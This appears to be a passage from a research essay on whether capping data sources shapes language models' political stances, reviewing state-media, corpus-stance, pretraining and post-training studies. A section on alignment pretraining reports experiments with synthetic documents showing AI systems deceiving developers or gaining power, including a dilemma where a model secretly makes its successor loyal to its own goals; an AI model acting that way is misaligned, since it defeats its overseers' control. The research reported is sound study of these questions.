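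The conditions also favoured a large effect. The researchers trained the model on the state text after all its other pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text best. They used LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. The effect weakened when they translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese. Commercial developers fine-tune their models in many languages, so the English-only version may overstate how much of the effect remains in a finished assistant.

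The comparison between the two sets of news also raises a problem for capping sources. Both sets came from the same newspapers, so a cap on each newspaper's share would treat scripted and unscripted articles alike, even though they affected the model differently.

### Answers from commercial models

Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they looked for signs of the same effect in the models' answers. A model should rely more on Chinese training text when it answers in Chinese. If that text contains a lot of state media, the model's Chinese answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government than its English ones.

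The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that the judges couldn't tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% for other questions. When a language model judged the answers, the rate for questions about China was 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The more capable model from each company showed the larger difference. Questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

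These audits show that the language of a question affects a model's answer, but not why. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, even without state involvement. The training experiment partly supports this explanation, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable. Another possibility is that developers tune their models differently for different languages.

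Models from different developers can also differ greatly. Across English and Chinese, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the prompts. Differences in training text might explain this, but so might later training or Chinese regulation.

The last study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. This restriction makes the country's own media more likely to supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than answers in English. In countries with the most press freedom, the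 answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the national language.

Waight and colleagues describe this result as correlational, though they did rule out some alternative explanations. The pattern mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so models aren't simply more positive about everything in, say, Turkmen. The pattern also held when they used other measures of media freedom. But countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including wealth and the amount of text online, and only ten of the 37 fall into the index's two worst categories. Fear of punishment could also make ordinary citizens write more favourably about their government, and that text would result from state control without coming from a state source.

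The models in these audits date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers say they have since replicated the memorisation test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country study with the newest models available when the paper came out.

### State media in 114 languages

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how common state media are in training data. They started with the outlets listed by State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public media by funding, ownership and editorial control. They then extracted every page from those outlets' web addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora made from Common Crawl. The resulting dataset contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. The study counts independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media.

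| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Of which from outlets rated as state-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
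| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

State media are most prominent in languages with little text online, as the argument about dominant sources would predict. But a high share doesn't necessarily represent one point of view. The Uyghur figure combines outlets from all countries, and the rest of its state media pages come from outlets without a rating. State Media Monitor also lists Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government that long published in Uyghur and was very critical of Beijing. The 17.8% may therefore include text from opposing sides. The figures count pages, not tokens.

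State media made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, but the share of those pages that came from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. Part of this rise depends on the ratings, because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. Those ratings moved the US government's broadcasters from independent to controlled, for example. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

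Li and colleagues attribute the jump after 2024 to publishers that blocked web crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Fan and colleagues found that a model loses little general knowledge when its training data leaves out sites that block crawlers, but they didn't measure whose views remained. When independent outlets block crawlers, the remaining outlets make up a larger share of the news in the training data, even if they publish no more than before.

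This dataset has not yet shown how training on state media affects a model. Li and colleagues instead tested retrieval, in which a model receives documents along with a question. For each of 251 disputed territories, they asked four models which country it belongs to, using the languages of the countries that claim it. In one setup, the model saw only state media from the country associated with the question's language. In another, it saw documents from a pool of all the claimants' state media.

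The mixed pool made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, the researchers' measure of factual accuracy. The models had a handful of retrieved documents in front of them when they answered, and a training mixture may work differently. Still, the result suggests that trying to fix a slant by adding sources with the opposite slant can make answers more even without making them more accurate.

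### From dominant sources to a cap

None of these three teams proposes a cap. Waight and colleagues want developers to pay closer attention to what is in their training data in each language, and Li and colleagues call for data selection that takes editorial control into account. Feng and colleagues suggest combining several models with different political leanings. In one of their hate speech tests, this combination was 90.2% accurate, compared with 88.8% for the best single model. There are several problems with using these teams' findings to argue for a cap.

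The training experiments used very different proportions from a normal mixture. State text made up all of the extra training data in the *Nature* experiment, but only 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, which covers 167 languages. The experiment shows that a model can learn a slant from a few thousand examples, but not how the slant would change if a developer reduced the state's share of a randomly ordered mixture from, say, 2% to 1%. That partly depends on whether a source's influence depends on its share of the data or its number of documents.

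A cap on each source's share of the whole corpus would also miss cases where one source dominates a language or subject. In English, all the world's state media together supply well under 1% of pages. State media in Uyghur supply 17.8% of the pages in that language, but those are only about 30,000 pages, a negligible part of a multilingual corpus. A developer would have to apply the cap within each language, and probably within each subject too, because material that makes up 1.64% of all Chinese documents can make up 24% of those that mention a particular political institution.

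#### One owner, many websites

Defining a source is an even bigger problem. The website with the most documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX is chinaz.com, an IT industry news site. It has 224,122 documents, or 0.12% of the total, so even a 1% cap per website would remove nothing.

State text is spread especially thinly. Only 12.2% of the documents that match state-coordinated media come from a known government or news website. The ten websites with the most matches account for about 21,400 of the 3.1 million matching documents, or less than 1%, although some documents in the corpus have no usable web address. These ten include a biotech company's site, a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. A developer could remove every known government and news website from the corpus and still keep most of the matching documents.

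Li and colleagues searched Chinese-language pages by web address and found that state media supply 0.2% of them. Waight and colleagues, who searched for copied text, found 1.64%. The corpora and the definitions of state media differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but searching by address clearly misses a lot of reprinted text.

A cap per owner would limit dominant sources better than a cap per website. The 640 state media outlets that Li and colleagues identified use 1,183 different web addresses, so a developer who counted addresses would often treat one outlet as two or more sources. If an owner has 30 news sites, each with 1% of the text on some subject, a 10% cap per website would not affect any of them, while a 10% cap per owner would cut their combined share from 30% to 10%.

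But it isn't always clear who the owner is. Among the Chinese sites with the most matches, one belongs to the State Council, one to the Communist Party's Central Committee, one to the party's Beijing committee and one to the city government of Urumqi. A company register might list these as four owners, though a political scientist would probably treat them as one. Even that broader definition of an owner would miss articles the government scripted for commercial newspapers it doesn't necessarily own.

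Databases such as State Media Monitor make a per-owner cap feasible for state media, but a developer would need a similar database for private media groups. A government trying to influence models could respond to a cap by giving its articles to more outlets it doesn't formally own.

#### What would replace the removed text

If a developer solved these problems and capped state media at 5% of Uyghur pages, they could keep the total at 166,000 by using pages from other sources about 16% more often, which is a small increase. But the mix of sources is probably much less balanced on politics than in the language as a whole. Suppose state media wrote 80 of every 100 pages about the government. To meet a 20% cap and still have 100 pages, the developer would keep 20 state media pages and use each of the other 20 pages four times. They could instead accept a quarter as much text on the subject,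 with 5 pages from state media and 20 from other sources.

Those 20 pages might come from two or three publishers, who would then dominate the subject. Developers already tend to repeat text in small languages many times, and the cap would multiply that repetition.

More text doesn't guarantee a different slant either. There are hundreds of millions of web pages in Chinese, so a developer could easily replace scripted news with ordinary pages. In the experiment with Llama 2, however, ordinary pages also made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, though less so than scripted news. Censorship may be part of the reason, since it removes criticism from the websites that would supply the replacement text. Capping the government's own articles can't restore criticism that censors deleted or that people were afraid to write.

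## The case that content matters and the source label does not

During pretraining, a model receives only the text of each page, without a label for the site it came from, unless a developer adds web addresses. If someone shuffled the source labels of an entire corpus and left the text alone, training would produce exactly the same model. A source can therefore affect a model's values only through the content of its documents, and a cap on each source's share can affect those values only to the extent that the source label predicts the content.

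A source label often predicts content badly. One publisher can print very different kinds of text, such as the scripted and unscripted articles that Waight and colleagues took from the same Chinese newspapers. Unconnected publishers can also print the same opinion. For example, a city council, a university, a packaging company and a primary school might all publish pages in favour of recycling. The pages have different owners and share no sentences, so neither a cap nor standard deduplication would limit them, and the training data would contain the same opinion four times.

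A standard identity in statistics makes the point more precise. If every document has a stance score, then across a corpus:

total variance of stance = variance between the sources' averages + average variance within sources

As the earlier formula implies, a cap can shift the average stance only if the sources' averages differ. Suppose every news site's average stance on some issue lies between +0.1 and +0.3, while individual articles range from −1 to +1. Changing the sites' shares then cannot bring the overall average below +0.1, but a developer who picked individual articles could set it almost anywhere. A developer can also increase the diversity of sources in a corpus without increasing the diversity of opinion, or the reverse.

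### Four corpora with similar stances

Ceron and colleagues, who tested models with statements from European voting advice websites, also measured the political content of the training data. They chose three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, because their training datasets overlap as little as possible. The four corpora they studied were Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 for Olmo 3, RefinedWeb for Falcon 2, and the Pile for Pythia. Dolmino 3 is a more heavily filtered mix from a later stage of Olmo 3's training. They drew a uniform random sample from each corpus, leaving out code and mathematics, and then removed documents that weren't in English. The final samples ranged from about 175,000 documents for the Pile to 474,000 for Dolma 3.

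Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where "neutral" includes everything without a clear political lean. If only one model detected a lean, the document received that model's label. If the two detected opposite leans, it received Gemma's label.

| Corpus | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
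| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifiers miss more left-leaning text. On 2,923 news articles that people had rated individually, the classifiers found 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a small set of documents from Dolma, they found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones.

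The classifiers also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. They labeled about 94% of the documents in Dolma 3 as neutral, so even a much lower error rate on neutral documents could account for a sizeable part of the other 6%.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also differ in subject. Topics common only on the left included affordable housing and minority rights, while topics common only on the right included gun laws, taxation and Christianity. To measure opinion on the same subjects, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents support or oppose each of eight policies. A corpus's stance on a policy is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In RefinedWeb, 839 sampled documents support stronger environmental protection and 217 oppose it, so the stance is (839 − 217)/(839 + 217) = 0.59.

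The researchers checked this classifier against 200 documents that two people had labelled. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, was 0.81 out of 1. It did worst on law and order, where only 69% of its labels were right.

The stances below are calculated from the counts for two of the corpora.

| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
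| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Expanded social welfare | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (such as budget cuts) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | −0.49 | −0.47 |

The correlation between these two columns is 0.997, and the average over all pairs of the four corpora is 0.96. But RefinedWeb comes entirely from Common Crawl, so its effective number of sources is 1, while the Pile's is 11.7. A developer who chose the Pile over RefinedWeb to get text from more collections would get almost the same political stances.

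These figures show that a corpus with many collections can have the same stances as a corpus with one, but they don't show that independent publishers tend to agree. Much of the Pile consists of scientific papers, code and legal texts, so most of its political documents probably come from a few web collections. The same web page can also appear in several corpora, even if they have no dataset in common.

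### What curation changed

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how large they are. If every stance in one corpus were half as strong as in another, the correlation would still be 1. The strength of stances can therefore differ even when the average correlation is 0.96, and Ceron and colleagues found some differences.

The stances in the Pile and Dolma 3 differ significantly on five of the eight policies. On open foreign policy and liberal economic policy, the Pile and RefinedWeb each differ significantly from both Olmo 3 corpora. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents varies more than chance would explain, from 1.66 in Dolmino 3 to 2.55 in the Pile.

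The researchers attribute these differences to curation, since the Pile and RefinedWeb are the less curated corpora. This counts against the strongest version of the view, because it means choices about data change how far a corpus leans. But those choices included filters and topic weights as well as each collection's share, the corpora also date from different years, and nobody has separated these causes. None of the choices reversed a stance on any of the eight policies.

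### What an outlet's name predicts

The same study directly compares labels with content, although the researchers did this to check their classifiers. They matched web addresses in three of the corpora to 94 popular US news outlets, leaving out the Pile because it doesn't record web addresses. They labelled an outlet left-leaning if more of its articles in the hand-rated news dataset leaned left than right, and right-leaning otherwise. This gave 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones.

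All three corpora lean left by this measure too, but by much more. In Dolma 3, 84.6% of the documents from these outlets come from left-leaning ones, a ratio of 5.5 to 1. The ratio for the whole corpus, based on the classifiers' labels for the text itself, is 1.77 to 1. For RefinedWeb, the ratios are 6.1 to 1 by outlet and 2.27 to 1 by text.

Some of this gap arises because the two measures cover different documents. News outlets may lean further left than the blogs and organisations that write most other political text. The rest arises because an outlet is labelled left-leaning even if it leans left only slightly, and its right-leaning articles then count as left-leaning too. A developer who used outlet labels to balance the corpus would correct for a much bigger imbalance than the text contains.

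Capping the 94 outlets would also miss most of the political text. Their documents make up about 1.3% of the Dolma 3 sample, while 6% of the sample has a political lean. So at least three-quarters of the left-leaning and right-leaning documents must come from other sources, and would remain even if a cap removed all 94 outlets.

### How closely the models match their data

Ceron and colleagues then compared the eight stances in each dataset with the stances of the model trained on it. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of model and dataset, five of which involve versions of Olmo 3. It was 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, and 0.88 between Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb. It was only 0.66 between the Pile and Pythia, which gave many invalid answers.

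This looks like good evidence that models absorb the opinions in their data. But because the corpora are so alike, it can't show which corpus a model got its stances from. If a model's stances have a correlation of r₁ with corpus A, and corpus A has a correlation of r₂ with corpus B, then the model's correlation with corpus B must lie within this range:

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Falcon 2's stances correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.88 (r₁), and RefinedWeb's correlate with the Pile's at 0.997 (r₂), so Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91. Falcon 2's training data didn't include the Pile, yet its stances match the Pile's better than Pythia's do, even though Pythia was trained only on the Pile. A high correlation therefore doesn't show which corpus a model was trained on.

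With only eight data points, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2's correlation runs from 0.46 to 0.98, from a loose relationship to a nearly perfect one.

The eight policies aren't independent either. The left tends to support four of them and oppose the other four, so any left-leaning corpus will tend to match any left-leaning model. If a model took the left-wing side on all eight with equal strength, without having learned anything specific about any of them, its stances would have a correlation of 0.91 with those in RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon 2's actual result. So the high correlations mostly reflect that both the data and the models lean left.

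Some evidence suggests that this lean starts in pretraining, because the Olmo 3 base model has it before any post-training. But the researchers say their correlations don't show that changing the data would change a model, which would take an experiment to establish.

### Changing the content and keeping the sources

The most direct experiment concerns how AI systems should behave, rather than politics. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models learn to behave well or badly from reading about other AI systems that do. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. The versions differed in their text about AI:

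- ordinary web text, with whatever it contains about AI
- the same text with most discussion of AI removed
- ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly
- ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well

The synthetic documents were written as news articles, research papers, lectures, textbook chapters and film summaries. In each one, an AI system chooses between an action its developers would want and a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving them or gaining power.

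The researchers tested the models on 4,174 dilemmas that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts on AI safety. Each dilemma had one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, a model designs its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. For 2,671 of the dilemmas, the synthetic documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no matching documents for them. They averaged the results over four wordings and both orders of the options.

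The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column gives the results after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, with a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Dilemmas with matching documents | Dilemmas without matching documents | Dilemmas with matching documents, after post-training |
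|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect than filtering out text about AI, even though the filter removed much more text than was added. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, using a broad list of terms that included "transformer" and combinations such as "robot" and "kills". The researchers suggest that the filtered model had never seen how an AI system should act.

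No ordinary cap on sources would have prevented this effect. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens, so they would pass a 10% cap, a 5% cap and probably any cap a developer would consider. If the cap counted by owner, each owner's share would be even smaller, since the researchers generated the documents with six language models from five developers. A cap per collection would have removed most of the ordinary web text and kept the influential documents, because DCLM comes entirely from Common Crawl.

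To compare the two kinds of synthetic document more directly, the researchers continued pretraining the finished base model on a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The model chose the misaligned option in 0.9% of the dilemmas the documents covered when those documents showed well-behaved AI, and in 73.5% when they showed badly behaved AI. The same kinds of language models had written both sets, in the same formats and about the same dilemmas, so no one could have told the sets apart by source label. After post-training, the rates were 9% and 43%, a smaller but still large gap.

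In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) took 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3 and inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents, leaving the documents' web addresses unchanged. A language model wrote the comments in the first person, judging the text up to that point by a list of principles that the researchers called a constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training data.

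After the same post-training, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on this text ranked truthfulness and justice as its highest values, while the model trained without the comments ranked learning and creativity highest. The model trained with the comments also chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often. In a smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, that difference was only about 2 points.

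The form of the comments also mattered. When Minder and colleagues replaced them with summaries or rewrote them in the third person, the smaller model did little better on a test of the constitution than one trained without comments.

### Objections to the experiments

The simplest objection to Tice and colleagues' results is that a model can choose the right letter in a test without behaving any better elsewhere. Guessing would produce a misaligned choice 50% of the time, so the 45% for ordinary web text may partly reflect a model that didn't understand the questions. That model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option because of its position. Part of the fall to 9% could come from better understanding rather than different values. But better understanding can't explain why documents on badly behaved AI raised the rate to 73.5%, much further from chance.

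A more serious objection is that the synthetic documents resemble the test. Each of the 2,671 dilemmas had about 2,800 documents on each side, describing similar situations and explaining the AI system's choice. The textbook dilemmas had no such documents, but the same model wrote them in the same format as the other dilemmas, and they cover many of the same themes.

Tice and colleagues say this similarity may be the main reason for the effect. They found that training on fiction with kind and reliable AI characters, including a version of Huckleberry Finn with an AI companion, worked much less well, even though these stories also presented AI favourably. The documents on well-behaved AI had little effect on broad personality traits such as agreeableness.

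OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same kind of documents on a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and left a third copy as it was. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training. On the original multiple-choice dilemmas, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller.

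In more realistic tests, the order mostly disappeared. When the models answered chat messages, the two kinds of documents usually had similar effects, and on some tests models trained on either kind behaved better than models trained without the extra documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. When the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools, they showed no significant average difference.

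OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents may have made AI safety more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved. If so, the effect came from the documents' topic, not the opinion they expressed. That would weaken the case for choosing training data by its stance, but it wouldn't be evidence that source labels matter.

Anthropic had more success with agents. It trained models on 41 million tokens of documents that explain how the models should behave and why. Combining this training with fine-tuning reduced agents' misbehaviour more than fine-tuning alone, with anywhere from 1,250 to 80,000 fine-tuning examples. A difference in the documents may partly explain why the results differed: Anthropic's explained a set of principles, whereas those in the OpenAI experiment mostly described how AI systems acted in particular situations.

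Tice and colleagues tested only one size of model and trained each version once, at a cost of about $35,000 each. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from other sizes. They wrote documents about fictional AI clerks that assign crews to trading ships, either by a fairness charter or by the lowest price. They then fine-tuned the models on cases where both principles led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the principles conflicted.

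The largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time when trained on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time when trained on documents about profit. Models with 12 and 27 billion parameters also followed their documents, but one with 4 billion did not. A small number of contrary fine-tuning examples largely undid the effect.

Baines and colleagues also found that documents raised compliance with a rule more when they showed the rule in use. They left two of the charter's rules out of the fine-tuning examples. In the largest model, training on documents about the charter raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without giving examples of AI clerks applying them.

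All these experiments test values that developers deliberately wrote into documents, mostly about how AI systems should act. Web text contains few descriptions of AI systems facing such choices, so a small number of new documents may have an unusually large effect. A model already trains on millions of documents about immigration or taxation, so adding 1% more might change its values on those topics much less.

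### Why a developer might still limit sources

A developer who accepts all this could still prefer to limit sources, because counting documents by web address takes very little computing power. By contrast, Ceron and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one GPU to classify the political lean of 100,000 documents. At that rate, the 9.97 billion documents in the Dolma 3 pool would take about 2.4 million GPU hours, or 120 times as many as Tice and colleagues used to train one of their models. Smaller classifiers would be faster, but the two that Ceron and colleagues trained had F1 scores of only 0.50 and 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the pair of large models.

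This objection weakens as models get cheaper. Minder and colleagues scored about 500 million documents for harmful content and had a language model write comments on 51 million of them. A developer could also classify only the documents that mention politics, or estimate the balance from a sample, as Ceron and colleagues did.

A rule that no owner may supply more than 10% of the text applies equally to every owner, and an outsider can check it without reading any articles. A rule about opinions is harder to set, because someone must be chosen to define the opinions and decide how much of each the model should see. The prompt for Ceron and colleagues' classifiers, for instance, defines left and right by the positions of the two main US parties, and treats "estate tax" as left-leaning and "death tax" as right-leaning. A European social democrat or an Indian nationalist might not fit either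 side.

Even people who apply the same instructions disagree. Ceron and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well their two annotators agreed. It was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. One of the annotators, a researcher on the project, settled the disagreements. This is reasonable in a research paper, but a developer who chose training data this way would let one person's judgement influence what millions of users read.

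Ceron and colleagues argue that true neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion the same space would mean including defences of Nazism, so they don't recommend an equal balance of opinions. They want developers to publish what their data contains, so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to it. Tice and colleagues likewise leave open which values a model should have.

Source limits also offer some protection against slants that nobody thought to look for. A content classifier detects only the opinions its designers included, such as the eight policies in this study. If a large publisher consistently favoured one company's products or one side in a little-known border dispute, the classifier would miss it, but a cap would still reduce the publisher's influence. The cap helps only if other publishers don't share the slant.

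However, a cap still raises the question of which opinions count, because the developer lets the existing supply of text from the other publishers determine the balance of opinion without checking what that balance is.

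## The case that post-training decides

Most people only use a language model after it has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference optimization and often reinforcement learning. A base model trained on the web can continue an argument for immigration as easily as one against it. SFT then trains the model on thousands of answers written in a particular manner, and it tends to keep answering that way, whichever side was more common in its pretraining data. If so, post-training would soon erase the small change in average stance that the cap produced in the earlier worked example.

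Developers also make most of their deliberate decisions about behaviour at this stage. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, took part in a September 2026 discussion published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese-language report on the discussion, Schulman said that post-training teams need many people because humans have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations.

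Some of the evidence for the other views also fits this one. Baines and colleagues used a few contrary fine-tuning examples to undo most of the effect of their documents about AI clerks. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's SFT data leans further left than its pretraining data.

### What SFT does to a model's stances

The most detailed evidence comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who measured models' stances repeatedly during post-training. They started with four base models, two from the Llama 3 family (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from the Qwen 3 family (4 and 8 billion). They fine-tuned each one on two public datasets:

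- WildChat, which contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5 (255,751 English training examples)
- Alpaca, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 tasks written by people (46,801 training examples)

At regular intervals they saved a copy of the model, put their 550 questions to it, and estimated the probability that its answers on each topic were supportive, neutral or opposed. They summarised the changes with two measures:

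drift magnitude = probability of a stance at the end of a training stage − its probability at the start

drift time = training steps until the stance comes close to its highest or lowest probability ÷ all training steps in the stage

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.5 would mean the stance took half of the training stage to get that close.

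On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Because the probabilities of supportive, neutral and opposing answers add up to 1, the probability of an opposing answer must have fallen by about 0.16 with Alpaca. The choice of dataset therefore determined whether the same base model became mainly more neutral or more supportive. The other models and topics showed the same general pattern.

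This took very little data. The WildChat run lasted about 6,000 steps of 128 examples each, and the researchers saved a copy of the model every 500 steps, so a drift time of 0.09 means the change was essentially complete by the first copy. By then the model had trained on about 64,000 examples of at most 2,048 tokens each, or at most 131 million tokens in total. Olmo 3's first pretraining stage used about 42,000 times that maximum.

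The new stances also resembled those in the fine-tuning data. Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples similar in meaning to their questions and classified the matches by stance. The matches were 72.3% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca.

In a sample of 500 "neutral" WildChat examples, 62% resembled refusals and 38% discussed the subject in a balanced way. If the sample is typical, about 45% of all relevant WildChat examples contained something like a refusal. The researchers attribute this to GPT-3.5, which tended to decline contested questions. So the Llama model mostly learned another company's policy on what to avoid, which is a change in refusals as much as in opinions.

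The measurements of the base models are less certain. The researchers added "Response:" to the prompts to help these models answer, but some continuations may still have gone off topic, and the classifier would probably count those as neutral. This error would make the base models look more neutral than they were, so it can't easily explain why neutrality rose after training on WildChat.

A bigger limitation is that all four base models came already pretrained from two developers. The experiment varied only the SFT data, and Bhatia and colleagues leave separating the effects of pretraining and SFT data to future work. The experiment shows that SFT can move a model's stances a long way, but it can't show that two copies of a model pretrained on different mixtures would end up with the same stances after the same SFT.

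### When preference data changes a stance

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training the fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs of answers each. They compared three methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), PPO and SimPO. PPO is older than DPO and uses a separate reward model. SimPO is a relative of DPO that makes no comparison with the starting model and only trains the model to score the better answer above the worse one by a fixed margin.

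The researchers describe the resulting changes as minimal, which is fair for DPO. With UltraFeedback, DPO changed no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by more than 0.13. But PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20, and SimPO by 0.27. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support for immigration, which the researchers count as evidence that SFT matters.

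The researchers suspected that so little changed because of the data rather than the methods. In most pairs, the better and worse answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Training on such pairs can make a model more polite or more thorough, but it gives the model almost no information about which side to take.

For this test, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position such as the death penalty and one opposing it. One version of the dataset marked the supportive answers as better, and the other marked the opposing ones. The table shows how much each version raised the probability of the stance it rewarded in the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

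| Topic | DPO, support marked as better | DPO, opposition marked as better | SimPO, support marked as better | SimPO, opposition marked as better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 | +0.81 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

PPO changed these stances by at most 0.14. According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO strengthens a stance the model already has, but moves the model only partway towards one it lacks. The immigration results fit that description, but the abortion results don't. A probability can't start below zero, so a rise of 0.90 means the model ended up opposing abortion in at least 90% of its answers. By the same reasoning, it opposed climate action in at least 57%. DPO with fewer than 10,000 pairs can therefore reverse a stance the model had after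 SFT.

The comparison between methods is less reliable. The researchers used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) twenty times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO, which could account for much of DPO's larger effect. PPO also appears to have a much larger effect in models fine-tuned on Alpaca, where the paper lists changes of up to 0.54. However, the listed changes are identical for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set is presumably a copying error.

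Either way, these results support the view that post-training determines a model's values, provided that the post-training data favors some stances over others. Popular preference datasets mostly don't, so the stances a model learns during SFT persist.

### One model behind thousands of conversations

A very large number of people started the conversations in WildChat, but GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and SFT trains a model to predict the answers given the questions. The effective number of sources is therefore 1 when counted by who wrote the text the model learns to imitate, even though it is high when counted by user. A developer could cap every website and publisher at 1% of the pretraining data and then fine-tune the model entirely on the answers of a single "teacher", a model whose outputs serve as training data for another.

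The obvious remedy is to cap each teacher's share of the post-training data, which would be much easier than capping sources in pretraining. If a developer combined the two datasets above, WildChat would supply 85% of the examples. To meet a 50% cap, the developer could discard four-fifths of WildChat, repeat Alpaca about five times, or have a second model answer half of WildChat's questions. A model can generate a few hundred thousand new answers quickly, whereas no developer could commission a few billion pages from new publishers in Uyghur for pretraining.

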